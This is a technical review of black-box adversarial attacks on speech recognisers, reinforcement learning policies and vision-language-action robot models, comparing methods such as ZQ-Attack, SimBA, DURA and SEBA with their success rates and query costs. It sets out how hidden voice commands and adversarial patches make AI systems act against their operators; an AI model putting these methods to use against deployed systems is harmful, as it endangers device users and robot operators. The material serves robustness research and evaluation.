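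*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZQ-Attack, which sends no queries to the target system. The attack hides a spoken command in a song. It first mixes in a synthetic voice speaking the command, at the lowest volume at which four open recognisers all transcribe it. It then uses the gradients of all four to make the added sound less noticeable while ensuring that they all still transcribe the command. Two of the recognisers are convolutional networks and two are transformers, because an example that fits only one design tends to fail on others. The average success rate fell from 100% to 81% when the attack used one recogniser instead of four.

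The targets were services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. ZQ-Attack succeeded for all ten commands on all four, at an average SNR of 21.91 dB, so the song had about 155 times the power of the added sound. Fang, Zhang and colleagues also ran Occam and KENKU, a 2023 attack that uses a few queries to adjust its settings, and asked 38 people to listen to examples from each. The last two columns give the share of commands that listeners recognised after hearing the audio twice.

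| Attack | Successes | SNR | Queries | Recognised over a loudspeaker | Recognised over headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 40 of 40 | 12.5 dB | 30,000 | 36% | 55% |
| KENKU | 27 of 40 | 12.7 dB | a few | 64% | 70% |
| ZQ-Attack | 40 of 40 | 21.9 dB | 0 | 4% | 23% |

Listeners could often make out what Occam had added. Even with ZQ-Attack, listeners wearing headphones reported background speech in 46% of the examples.

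In reporting the 100%, Fang, Zhang and colleagues counted a command as a success if at least one of the set of examples ZQ-Attack produced for it worked. Every command also succeeded by that rule on 16 open-source recognisers, but an average of 65% of the individual examples worked. An attacker who could not query the target would not know which example to choose, and the first one might fail about a third of the time.

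ZQ-Attack also succeeded on 20 more commands against the same four services, and on all ten original commands against Whisper large-v3, then the latest version. More accurate recognisers tended to be easier to attack, possibly because they are better at picking up faint speech.

Largely the same team studied a related problem in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They added a perturbation to recordings of two people speaking at once to make the recogniser transcribe only one of them. They computed the perturbation with gradients on one open model, where it always worked. On average, 52% of the examples transferred to Whisper and 48% to Microsoft's service. These are shares of individual examples, so the comparable figure for ZQ-Attack is 65%, not 100%.

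*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs a recording's features instead of its waveform. A pretrained speech encoder extracts the features, the attacker alters them using the gradients of an open recogniser, and a second network turns them back into sound. The aim is to cause a high error rate while a listener still hears the original words.

These transfer attacks use gradients to find sounds that work, and they succeed because different recognisers respond to similar sounds. They don't test whether random steps and a returned score could do the same, so they aren't evidence for the 2019 suggestion. They do give attackers less practical reason to try it, since an attacker who can download good recognisers may not need the target's score.

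### Playback through the air and compression

An attack on a smart speaker has to work after the audio is played through a loudspeaker, crosses a room and is picked up by a microphone. None of Carlini and Wagner's 2018 examples did. Devil's Whisper succeeded with 98% of its commands on four commercial assistants, but the standard was lenient, since a command counted as a success if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays.

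Zheng, Jiang and colleagues could not use Occam on devices, so they built NI-Occam, a transfer attack that makes no queries. It succeeded for 52% of commands across five assistants, with each command played up to three times from about 15 centimetres away. Playing the command over the original audio succeeded for 20%, and listeners nearly always recognised the command.

ZQ-Attack succeeded for all ten commands on both Siri and Alexa. The average SNR was 15.8 dB, so the added sound had to be about four times as powerful, relative to the song, as in the files sent to online services. For each command, Fang, Zhang and colleagues made ten examples and played each up to three times. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked. The loudspeaker stood about ten centimetres from the device in a quiet office, so the result is weak evidence about noisy rooms or longer distances. PhantomSound reports working attacks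 on five voice-controlled devices, and success rates above 95% in bypassing three systems that check whether a voice comes from a live person.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues also processed their audio files before sending them to the services. Averaging each sample with its neighbours left at least 39 of the 40 attacks working. Reducing the sampling rate to 10 kHz and restoring it, which removes all sound above 5 kHz, left 38 working. The attack probably survives because much of what it adds resembles ordinary speech, which has most of its energy at lower frequencies. Taori and colleagues' genetic search used noise above 7 kHz, which the same resampling would have removed completely.

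Reducing the sampling rate only partly simulates audio compression. Formats such as MP3 also discard detail at the frequencies they keep, and internet calls add further losses. According to *ALIF*, an earlier attack called TAINT accounts for the effects of an internet call during its search and is more robust.

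## Attacks that use a policy's action scores

An attacker who freezes a game at one observation can treat the policy much like an image classifier, sending altered versions of the same screen and comparing the action scores. Unlike a labeled photograph, the screen doesn't come with a correct answer, so the attacker uses the action the policy chooses on the unaltered screen as the reference and tries to make the policy choose another.

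### The margin between two actions

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, expressed this goal as a single number. Let o be the action with the highest score on the unaltered observation s, and let p_j(s + δ) be the score of action j after the perturbation δ. The margin is the best other action's score minus the original action's score:

margin = [highest p_j(s + δ) among all j ≠ o] − p_o(s + δ).

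With the earlier Q-values of 3.1 for "up", 2.9 for "stay" and 1.4 for "down", the margin starts at −0.2. Raising the Q-value for "stay" to 3.2 increases the margin to 0.1.

If a policy always takes the action with the highest score, a positive margin proves that the chosen action has changed. At least one action j then has p_j(s + δ) > p_o(s + δ), so the policy no longer takes o. If the margin is negative, o still has the highest score and the policy still takes it. For a policy that samples from its action probabilities, a positive margin means only that o is no longer the most likely action.

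Attacks on image classifiers use the same quantity with the sign reversed. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for example, an attack succeeds when the margin loss falls below zero.

Earlier attacks on policies had instead maximised the distance between the action probabilities before and after the perturbation, but this distance can be larger for a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged than for one that switches it. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09. Changing them to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 moves them a distance of 0.52 but only raises the probability of the action the policy already takes. Changing them to 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09 moves them only 0.07 and switches the action.

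Qu and colleagues used the margin for DQN too, after converting its Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. The softmax keeps the actions in the same order, so it changes the margin's size but not its sign.

The margin treats every wrong action alike, although some do far more harm than others. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pushed the target policy towards its lowest-scoring action. They pointed out that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise that of the worst. An attacker who wants a particular action w would instead raise p_w minus the highest score among the other actions. By the same proof, the policy takes w once this difference is positive.

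Some policies output continuous values, such as a steering angle or several numbers that describe a robot's movement, instead of choosing from a list of actions. The attacker then has no other action whose score it can raise above the chosen one's, so it measures the distance between actions instead. If a(s) is the action on observation s, an untargeted attack tries to increase ‖a(s + δ) − a(s)‖², and a targeted attack tries to reduce ‖a(s + δ) − a*‖², where a* is the action the attacker wants. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, used the untargeted version in a gradient attack on a robot arm. For policies that output a probability distribution, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

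No value of these distances marks success the way zero does for the margin. Changing a steering angle from 0.10 to 0.12 changes the action, but the car may stay on the road. The attacker has to choose a threshold or watch what happens next.

### A few pixels in Atari games

Qu and colleagues attacked policies for six Atari games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. For each game, they took four fully trained policies from a public collection, one each trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. The PPO, A2C and ACKTR policies output action probabilities.

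The attack limited the number of pixels it could change, with limits from one to ten, but could give each pixel any brightness. A candidate perturbation was a list of pixel positions and brightness changes. A genetic search kept ten candidates, carried the best fifth into the next generation, and filled the other places by combining and mutating candidates. It stopped when the margin became positive or after 400 evaluations for that frame.

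In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the average return by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN policy's score from 10,000 to 0. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to defeat most of the policies almost completely.

The search did not attack every frame. Qu and colleagues chose frames by the entropy of the action probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

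entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_m ln p_m) / ln m,

where m is the number of actions. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give 0.73, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.10. A low value means that the policy strongly prefers one action. In Pong this tended to happen when the ball was close to the paddle, which is when a wrong move costs a point. The attacker struck only when the entropy was below a chosen threshold.

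Under a strict threshold, changing one pixel in each of an average of six frames cut the DQN policy's Breakout score from 224 points to 13.7. Episodes averaged 535 frames, so the attack changed about 1% of them. The player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six attacked frames is about one per life, which helps explain why so few were enough. The PPO policy also lost much of its return, but after 27 attacked frames.

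For DQN, the entropy depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on the policy's preferences. The Q-values 3.1, 2.9 and 1.4 give an entropy of 0.85. If every reward were ten times as large, the Q-values would be 31, 29 and 14 and the entropy would be 0.33, although the policy would make the same choices. A threshold that selects the critical frames for one DQN policy may therefore select too many or too few frames for another.

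The results show that very small changes can ruin a game, but they don't show how much the score helped to find those changes. A single pixel can change in about 1.8 million ways (84 × 84 positions and 256 brightness levels), and 400 queries test about one in 4,500 of these. Either many single-pixel changes work or the margin guides the search well. A control with randomly chosen pixels could have separated these explanations, but Qu and colleagues did not run one.

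### Estimating a policy's gradient

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated gradients instead of searching for a few pixels to change. Estimating a full gradient by finite differences takes two queries per pixel, or 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries for one screen. Doing this separately for all four screens in an Atari observation would take 56,448.

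To save queries, Xiao and colleagues used the fact that pixels with steep slopes tend to lie close together:

1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate the slope for each.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope is above a threshold, in either direction.
3. Estimate the slopes of their neighbours, skipping any already measured.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new pixels.

They proved that the neighbour search finds a larger share of steep pixels than random sampling does, if steep pixels have enough steep neighbours. Suppose 10% of pixels are steep, so random sampling finds one in every ten tries. The neighbour search does better as long as a moderately steep pixel's neighbour is flat less than 90% of the time. The proof also assumes that slopes change gradually from one pixel to the next and that the pattern holds throughout the search.

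The main test was on a DQN policy in TORCS, a driving simulator, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 or 0.1. The neighbour search took about 1,230 queries per image for ten rounds and about 6,000 for 100 rounds, both well below the 14,112 needed for full finite differences. Xiao and colleagues report that the search reduced the policy's return about as much as full finite differences did. In the same simulator, full finite differences did more damage than perturbations transferred from a separately trained policy.

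Xiao and colleagues also attacked policies for Pong, Enduro and two simulated robots, and ran separate attacks that changed properties of the environment itself, such as the friction of the road.

### Queries per second

In all these experiments, the simulator could be paused while the attacker searched. In a live game with 15 decisions a second, as in the earlier example, 400 queries per frame would require 400 × 15 = 6,000 answers a second, or one every 0.17 milliseconds. Full finite differences would require 211,680 answers a second, and the ten-round neighbour search about 18,500. The policy must also return scores for these trial screens without acting on them. Xiao and colleagues classed both of their frame-by-frame query attacks as too slow for real time.

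The problem disappears if decisions are slow. Qu and colleagues give the example of policies that recommend treatment for patients with sepsis, where time may pass between receiving the data and acting on it. For faster systems, researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of queries or make them in advance.

An attacker can reuse the last perturbation, because neighbouring frames look alike and a change that fooled the policy on one may fool it on the next. Qu and colleagues tested this on four randomly chosen frames from each of the six games, adding the best perturbation from the previously attacked frame to the starting population. The search generally succeeded much sooner than from a random start, and on some frames the old perturbation worked without any search. On other frames, the search from a random start sometimes failed to find a successful perturbation.

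Attacking only a few frames reduces the total number of queries. At up to 400 queries per frame, attacking six frames takes at most 2,400 queries, while attacking all 535 could take 214,000. The required query rate stays the same, because the attacker still has only 67 milliseconds for the 400 queries on each chosen frame. The entropy rule also tends to select frames in which the policy is confident, where the margin starts far below zero and the action may be harder to change.

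Other rules for choosing frames have the same limitation. Yu and Sun describe earlier attacks that targeted frames where the policy's estimate of future reward was high, or where the policy gave the best action a much higher probability than the worst.

The attacker can also use the same perturbation on many frames. Xiao and colleagues collected the first k frames of an episode, averaged the estimated gradients over them, and added the resulting perturbation to every later frame. In TORCS, 10 frames were too few for a reliable perturbation, but 60 worked reasonably well. In Pong, 10 were enough, while in Enduro, another driving game, 160 worked better than 60.

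With full finite differences, 60 frames take about 847,000 queries. Xiao and colleagues reduced this by using only the 20% of frames (12 of the 60) in which the Q-values varied most between actions, where a wrong choice should also matter most. At about 6,000 queries per frame, the total is about 72,000. Sixty frames last four seconds at 15 decisions a second, so a live attacker would probably have to make the queries afterwards and use the perturbation later in the episode or in another one. Applying it to new frames requires no further queries.

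Yu and Sun also moved the queries to an earlier stage, but did so by using the target policy's responses to train a second network. Once trained, this network turns each clean screen into an adversarial one in a single pass.

### Whether guided attacks beat random noise

An attacker gains little from reading the policy's action scores if random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation lowers the return just as much. Two papers from 2019 reported opposite conclusions about the effect of such noise.

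Xiao and colleagues found that adding uniform random noise to the driving policy's observations was "not effective". A perturbation computed from estimated gradients lowered the return almost as much as one computed from true gradients.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) argued that earlier work lacked a random jamming baseline. They recorded 500 episodes of a policy's play and trained a model that predicted its next actions with 82% to 97% accuracy. They used that model's gradients to perturb the policy's observations, without querying the policy. The perturbations changed individual actions more often than Gaussian noise of the same size, but lowered the return hardly any more than the noise did.

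| | Xiao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | TORCS | Cartpole, Space Invaders, Pong |
| Noise | Uniform; one pattern for all frames | Gaussian |
| Size | L∞ of 0.05 or 0.1 | L2 of 0.8 was enough in Pong; 4.0 was necessary in Space Invaders |
| Typical change per pixel | 0.03 or 0.06 | 0.01 in Pong; 0.05 in Space Invaders |
| Source of the guided perturbation | Gradients estimated by querying the policy | Gradients of a model that imitates the policy |
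| Effect of noise on return | Little | About as much as the guided perturbation |

The typical changes are calculated from the stated sizes, assuming one screen of 84 by 84 pixels. By this calculation, the noise that did little in TORCS was at least three times as strong per pixel as the noise that was enough to make the policy fail in Pong, so stronger noise in Zhao and colleagues' tests cannot explain the disagreement.

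The choice of games is one likely reason. Zhao and colleagues found that attacking Space Invaders took a perturbation five times as long as attacking Pong did, so a driving simulator could easily differ by a similar factor. The form of the noise may matter too, because a policy can judge motion from the differences between successive screens, and a pattern that is the same on every screen cancels out of those differences.

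The guided attacks also differed in strength. Xiao and colleagues measured the victim policy's responses, while Zhao and colleagues relied on an imitation of the policy. The latter attack weakened as the game went on, perhaps because the policy reached situations that were missing from the imitation's training data. Zhao and colleagues' finding is therefore strong evidence that a transferred perturbation can be little better than noise, but weak evidence about attacks that query the policy.

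Zhao and colleagues extended their criticism to earlier attacks, including white-box ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 experiments of Huang, Papernot and colleagues. In many of those experiments, a gradient-based change of 0.001 per pixel halved the return. Such a change has an L2 length of at most 0.17, about a fifth of the length that was enough in Pong. The comparison is rough because the policies were different.

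Zhao and colleagues were still right to ask for a noise baseline. Changing an action is easier than lowering the return, and only a test with noise of the same size on the same game can show how much of the drop in return came from the score guidance.

### When the attacker sees only the action

An attacker who sees only which action a policy chose cannot compute the margin. Decision-based attacks from image research can still work on a saved observation, with the chosen action as the label. HopSkipJump, as *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, adds random noise until the label changes, then finds the boundary between the two labels by binary search between the noisy input and the original. It estimates the boundary's direction there, moves to a better point, and repeats.

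Decision-based attacks are hard to run in real time because they need so many queries. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that they take thousands of queries on images. For a policy that makes 15 decisions a second, 2,000 queries per frame would mean 30,000 queries a second. Zhao and colleagues ruled out decision-based attacks because they considered continuous querying infeasible in reinforcement learning.

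Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, took the same view of existing decision-based attacks that estimate gradients. They trained a network to produce perturbations, using only the labels the target returned. After training, the network fooled one CIFAR-10 classifier on about half the images without further queries. They used reinforcement learning to build the attack, but their targets were image and time-series classifiers, so their results are not evidence about policies.

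The 2024 survey lists SimBA and several decision-based attacks among the methods available against reinforcement learning agents. *SEBA* (2025), which presents a black-box attack on policies that act on images, cites SimBA and Square Attack. The survey's list shows which methods could apply, but not how much they would reduce a policy's return.

Not seeing scores hinders an attacker much less when actions are continuous. If a small perturbation changes a robot's planned movement from 4.0 to 3.9 centimetres, the attacker can tell from the action whether the attack is making progress. An attack with access only to actions is decision-based by definition, but it can use the distance to a target action the way a score-based attack uses a score.

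### Robot policies that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and returns a movement. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked two open models of this kind, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The attacker sees only the movements the model returns, and places a patch, such as a printed picture, in the robot camera's view. The patch covers a limited area but can look like anything.

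The attack, DURA, tries to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. It minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and target actions, weighting the hand's position most, its rotation less and the gripper least. DURA averages this distance over frames from many tasks, so one patch has to work on all of them.

DURA makes its patch with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in steps. It changes the compressed representation inside the model rather than the patch's pixels. At each step, DURA tests K random variations of the representation and estimates a direction from their losses. It then moves the representation against that direction and lets the generator take its next step, which keeps the patch looking natural. NES estimates a direction in much the same way, but tests variations in opposite pairs instead of one at a time.

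The default is K = 2,048 queries per update and 100 updates, or 204,800 queries per patch. The count may be higher if each image counts as a query, because the method tests each variation on a whole batch of frames. The attacker makes all of these queries before placing the patch, so the robot's speed does not matter.

Han and colleagues measured the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed. For comparison, they used NES to search the patch's pixels directly with the same number of queries.

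| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Pixels found with NES | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA | 86.0% | 100% |

The ordinary picture serves as a baseline, the role Zhao and colleagues intended for random noise. On OpenVLA, the NES patch caused a failure rate only 2.8 points higher than this unoptimised picture did, so nearly all of its apparent effect came from having a patch in view. DURA used the same feedback and number of queries, so its much better result came from where it searched.

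DURA also depends on making many queries. In a test with different values of K, its success rate rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048, while the pixel search's rate stayed between about 40% and 48%.

Han and colleagues then printed a patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The main text does not give the number of trials or specify whether the patch came from the query-based version of DURA or from one that uses gradients.

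Attackers can also alter the instruction instead of the image. *SABER* (2026) does this with a search guided by the outcomes of whole runs rather than by action scores.

Unguided noise can disrupt these robots too. Yan and colleagues added several kinds of noise to OpenVLA's camera images, and the average failure rate ranged from 48% for Gaussian noise to 85% for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Their results table includes no failure rate without noise, and they ran each task only five times. Han and colleagues' runs without a patch are a rough baseline, since both papers used versions of OpenVLA trained for the same set of simulated tasks.

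By that comparison, Gaussian noise made little difference to two of the four groups of tasks. The failure rate was 21% with noise and 15% without it on tasks that test spatial relations, and 19% with noise and 21% without it on tasks that test different goals. On tasks that test object recognition, however, it was 87% with noise and 12% without it. The noise was strong. Its standard deviation was 30, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, which is about twice the typical per-pixel change in the strongest noise that Xiao and colleagues found ineffective in TORCS.

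## Attacks that use the reward a policy collects

An attacker who targets action scores assumes that a worse action will reduce the reward. Using the return as the score removes that assumption, because the return is what the attacker wants to lower. However, the return is much harder to search with, because it is known only at the end of an episode, depends partly on chance, and combines the effects of every action.

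### A two-step example

Suppose a policy makes two decisions. It first goes left, middle or right, and then chooses between two further actions. The table gives the return for each combination.

| First action | Return after the better second action | Return after the worse second action |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 8 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 9 | −50 |

A Q-value is the total reward expected from an action if the policy acts well afterwards, so the Q-values for the first decision are 10, 4 and 9. Without an attack, the policy goes left and collects 10.

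An attacker who forces the lowest-scoring action, as Yu and Sun did, sends the policy to the middle. The return falls to 4, and a second attack cannot lower it further because both second actions there give the same return. The attacker does more damage by forcing the policy to the right and then forcing the worse second action. The first of these attacks lowers the Q-value of the action taken only from 10 to 9, but the second brings the return down to −50.

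An attacker sometimes does best by leaving an action unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid in which the best and worst routes leave one cell in the same direction. An attacker who changes the action at every step therefore steers the policy away from the worst outcome too. A second grid shows that choosing when to attack is not enough unless the attacker can also choose which wrong action the policy takes.

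### How many episodes one comparison takes

If SimBA's score is a return, the attacker has to average over several episodes to tell an improvement from luck. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, and a perturbation lowers the average return by 10. With n episodes for each of the two options, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

100 × √(2/n).

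For a difference of 10 to reach the usual 1.96 standard errors, n must be 2 × (1.96 × 100 / 10)², or about 770 episodes per option. Even then, the attacker would miss a true difference of 10 about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,570 episodes per option.

SimBA needed about 400 accepted steps for a typical ImageNet photograph. Trying 400 directions at 1.5 trials per direction and 770 episodes per trial would take 462,000 episodes. If each episode lasts 535 frames, the average in Qu and colleagues' Breakout test, that is about 190 days of play at 15 decisions a second. Detecting a perturbation that lowers the return by 100 takes only about eight episodes per option, but a single small random step is unlikely to lower it that much.

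An attacker also cannot tell from the return which change helped, because perturbing each of the 535 frames differently still yields only one number.

The comparison needs less simulation if the attacker can reset the simulator. The attacker can start both options from the same saved state and use the same random numbers, so that luck affects both returns similarly and partly cancels out. If the returns have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference falls to a tenth, and about 77 pairs of episodes are enough. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, one episode per option is enough. The attacker can also restart just before a critical moment and skip the rest of the episode.

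These savings may shrink once the perturbation changes an action, because the two runs may then diverge and their returns become less correlated. A perturbation that works for one sequence of chance events may also fail on others. A game or robot in live use usually cannot be reset, so the attack also depends on how closely the simulator resembles it.

### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave a formal description of an attack on a whole episode. In each state s, the attacker shows the policy a false observation s̃ from a permitted set B(s), such as all screens within a given distance of the true one. The policy acts on the false observation, while the environment moves on from the true state. For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the lowest expected return that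 the attacker can cause from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) × E[reward + γV(next state)],

where γ is the discount factor. For each permitted observation, the attacker works out which actions the policy would take, what reward they would earn, and how much damage would still be possible afterwards. The attacker then picks the observation with the lowest total. In the two-step example, with no discounting and an attacker who can force any action, the values after going left, middle and right are 8, 4 and −50. The minimum is −50, so the attacker sends the policy right.

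Zhang and colleagues also proved a link between action probabilities and return. The largest possible loss of return from any state is at most

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest shift in action probabilities),

where the shift is the total probability that a permitted perturbation can move from some actions to others. A policy whose probabilities hardly change therefore keeps most of its return. The bound is loose, however. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the first three factors multiply to about 19,800, although the return can never exceed 100. The bound then rules out a total loss only if the shift is below about half a percentage point. It also works in one direction only, since a large shift in the probabilities may do no harm.

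When the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The policy and the game together form the attacker's environment, the attacker's action is the false observation, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses standard reinforcement learning to train an attacking network in this setup. The network proposes a perturbation, and the attacker trims it to the permitted size. To train the network, the attacker must run the policy and see the rewards, but doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients.

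The learned attacker was tested on simulated walking robots. On two of these, Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack made the robot stop moving, which left it with less than a tenth of its usual reward. The learned attacker made the robot run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a small grid world and a policy stored as an exact table instead of a neural network. The attacker could shift the observed position by one cell, which made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The attack worked because the policy always treated the observed position as the true one, so using a network that responds smoothly to its input would not have prevented it.

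A learned attacker can use the reward from every step. In a 500-step episode, reinforcement learning gets 500 rewards from which to estimate how much each perturbation contributed, while a random search on the return gets only one number. The attacker can also apply what it learned in one state to similar states, whereas SimBA starts again on every input. Once trained, the attacking network produces each perturbation in one pass, without further queries. Xiao and colleagues had already trained an attacking network in 2019, using the negative of the victim's reward, but they had access to the victim's weights.

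Training the attacker becomes difficult when observations are large, because each of its actions has as many numbers as the observation. Qiaoben and colleagues warn that such attackers can be inefficient in Atari games, where each state has more than 6,000 numbers by their count. Developers who alternate between training a policy and training an attacker, to make the policy more robust, face the same difficulty. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) suggests that training the attacker could be the bottleneck in practice.

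Qiaoben and colleagues split the problem into two stages. They first trained a separate policy to collect as little reward as possible in the game, which means choosing among a few game actions instead of thousands of pixel values. They then perturbed the victim's observations to make it act like this policy. They report that the attack brought the reward close to its minimum in several Atari games. The second stage is a targeted attack on the victim's action probabilities, so a score-guided random search could in principle carry it out, using the first policy to choose the target actions.

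### How SEBA learns from rewards

*SEBA* uses rewards to learn how to perturb images, but does not apply reinforcement learning directly to the pixels. The attacker sees the images, queries the victim for its actions, observes the rewards and trains several networks of its own.

A critic estimates how much discounted reward the victim will still collect after seeing an altered image and acting on it. The attacker trains it towards the target

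reward + γ × (critic's estimate for the next altered image and the victim's next action).

If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next estimate is 5, the target is 5.5. The critic can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end.

A generator turns each clean image into a perturbation of at most 8/255 per value. The attacker trains it to lower the critic's estimate and to fool a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish altered images from clean ones. The critic belongs to the attacker, who can therefore use its gradients without access to the victim's gradients.

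A world model predicts the next image and reward, so the attacker can add four imagined steps to every real one. The victim policy still has to choose the actions in the imagined steps.

Training alternates 20 times between improving the critic and improving the generator. On simulated robots, training took 160,000 steps in the real environment and 800,000 victim queries. Without the world model, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 environment steps. Training the critic on clean images instead of altered ones made the attack weaker, and in the Walker Walk task the victim's return under attack rose from 36 to 118.

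### SimBA against learned policies

*SEBA* also tests the 2019 suggestion on policies most directly, because it runs SimBA and Square Attack against the same victims. The tests used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each policy received images and returned continuous movements, and every attack had the same limit of 8/255. PGD is a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps. The table gives average returns, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

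| Task | No attack | PGD | SimBA | Square Attack | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 183 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 752 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 258 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 2.7 | 871 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 652 | 1.3 |
| Victim queries per step during the attack | 0 | 20 | 400 | 202 | 0 |

SimBA cut the return by 93% or more on all five tasks. SEBA had the lowest average return on each task, but on Reacher Hard and Hopper Stand the difference between it and SimBA was smaller than the variation between runs.

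SimBA's score must have come from the victim's output rather than the return, because none of the attacks queried the environment while choosing a perturbation. The main text does not specify the score, but since the victim returns movements, it may have been the distance between the original movement and the new one. The result therefore supports the 2019 suggestion for scores computed from a policy's output, with the return used to measure the damage afterwards.

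Two results call for caution. SimBA did more damage than PGD on four of the five tasks, although PGD had the victim's true gradients. Those gradients should have helped if both attacks had the same objective, so the objectives probably differed or the PGD settings were poor. SimBA also beat Square Attack on every task, whereas Square Attack was clearly better on images in Krone and colleagues' comparison. Square Attack had about half as many queries here, and its stripes and squares may suit image classifiers better than these policies.

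The comparison has no random noise baseline, but Square Attack partly substitutes for one because it uses the full permitted change from the start. It had no effect on Reacher Hard, so noise of the same size is unlikely to explain why SimBA reduced the return on that task from 871 to 2.7.

SimBA's main drawback is that it makes 400 queries at every step. After 2,000 steps, a little over two minutes of play at 15 decisions a second, it has made 800,000 queries, as many as SEBA's whole training. An attacker who can pause the policy and wants to disrupt it only briefly would need fewer queries with SimBA, and would not need to observe any rewards. SEBA is better for long or real-time attacks because it makes no queries once trained.

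The attacker from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues was adapted to images for the same comparison. After four million environment steps, the attacked policy collected returns between 272 and 631. Each perturbation had 21,168 numbers (3 × 84 × 84), which supports the concern about large observations.

SEBA also reduced the victim's score in three Atari games, from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. Its training used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 victim queries. A learned attacker with access to the victim's gradients reduced the scores further in all three games. The Atari test did not include SimBA or Square Attack.

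### Random search on physical parameters

Xiao and colleagues used random search to find changes to the physics of the environment, instead of the policy's observations, and judged each change by the outcome of a whole run. They varied the mass and inertia of the robot's body parts in HalfCheetah (32 numbers) and Hopper, a one-legged robot (20 numbers). In the TORCS driving simulator, they varied 10 numbers for the friction and bumps of the road. All changes stayed within 10% of the original values.

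The attacks aimed to cause a specific failure after a set number of steps, such as Hopper turning over or the car leaving the road and hitting an obstacle. The score was the distance between the state the victim reached and the target failure state. The random search tried new physical parameters at random and checked where the victim ended up. The learned search used reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters, with a reward of 1 divided by the distance.

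| Environment | Distance after random search | Distance after learned search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The learned search was better each time. It reduced the distance by 9% in TORCS and 27% in HalfCheetah, and it reached the target almost exactly in Hopper. The reward may have helped in Hopper, because it rises steeply near the target, from 0.5 at a distance of 2 to about 590 at 0.0017.

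These results are weak evidence about SimBA because the random search, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, made fresh proposals and did not build on the best one so far. The results also list only the final distances, not the number of trials. A search that keeps improvements would be easy to test here because there are so few parameters. At 1.5 trials per direction, trying all 32 of HalfCheetah's parameters once would take about 48 runs, if repeated runs with the same parameters end in the same state.

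### Attacks that use neither scores nor rewards

Some recent attacks lower the return without measuring it. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) attacked policies that have to work together. Their attacker cannot see actions or rewards and cannot query the policies.

The first attack, Misalign, requires only the team's observations. Teammates often see related things, so the attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others'. The attacker then uses this network's gradients to find small perturbations that make the observations hard to predict from one another. For example, two agents that have to catch the same target may now see it in different places.

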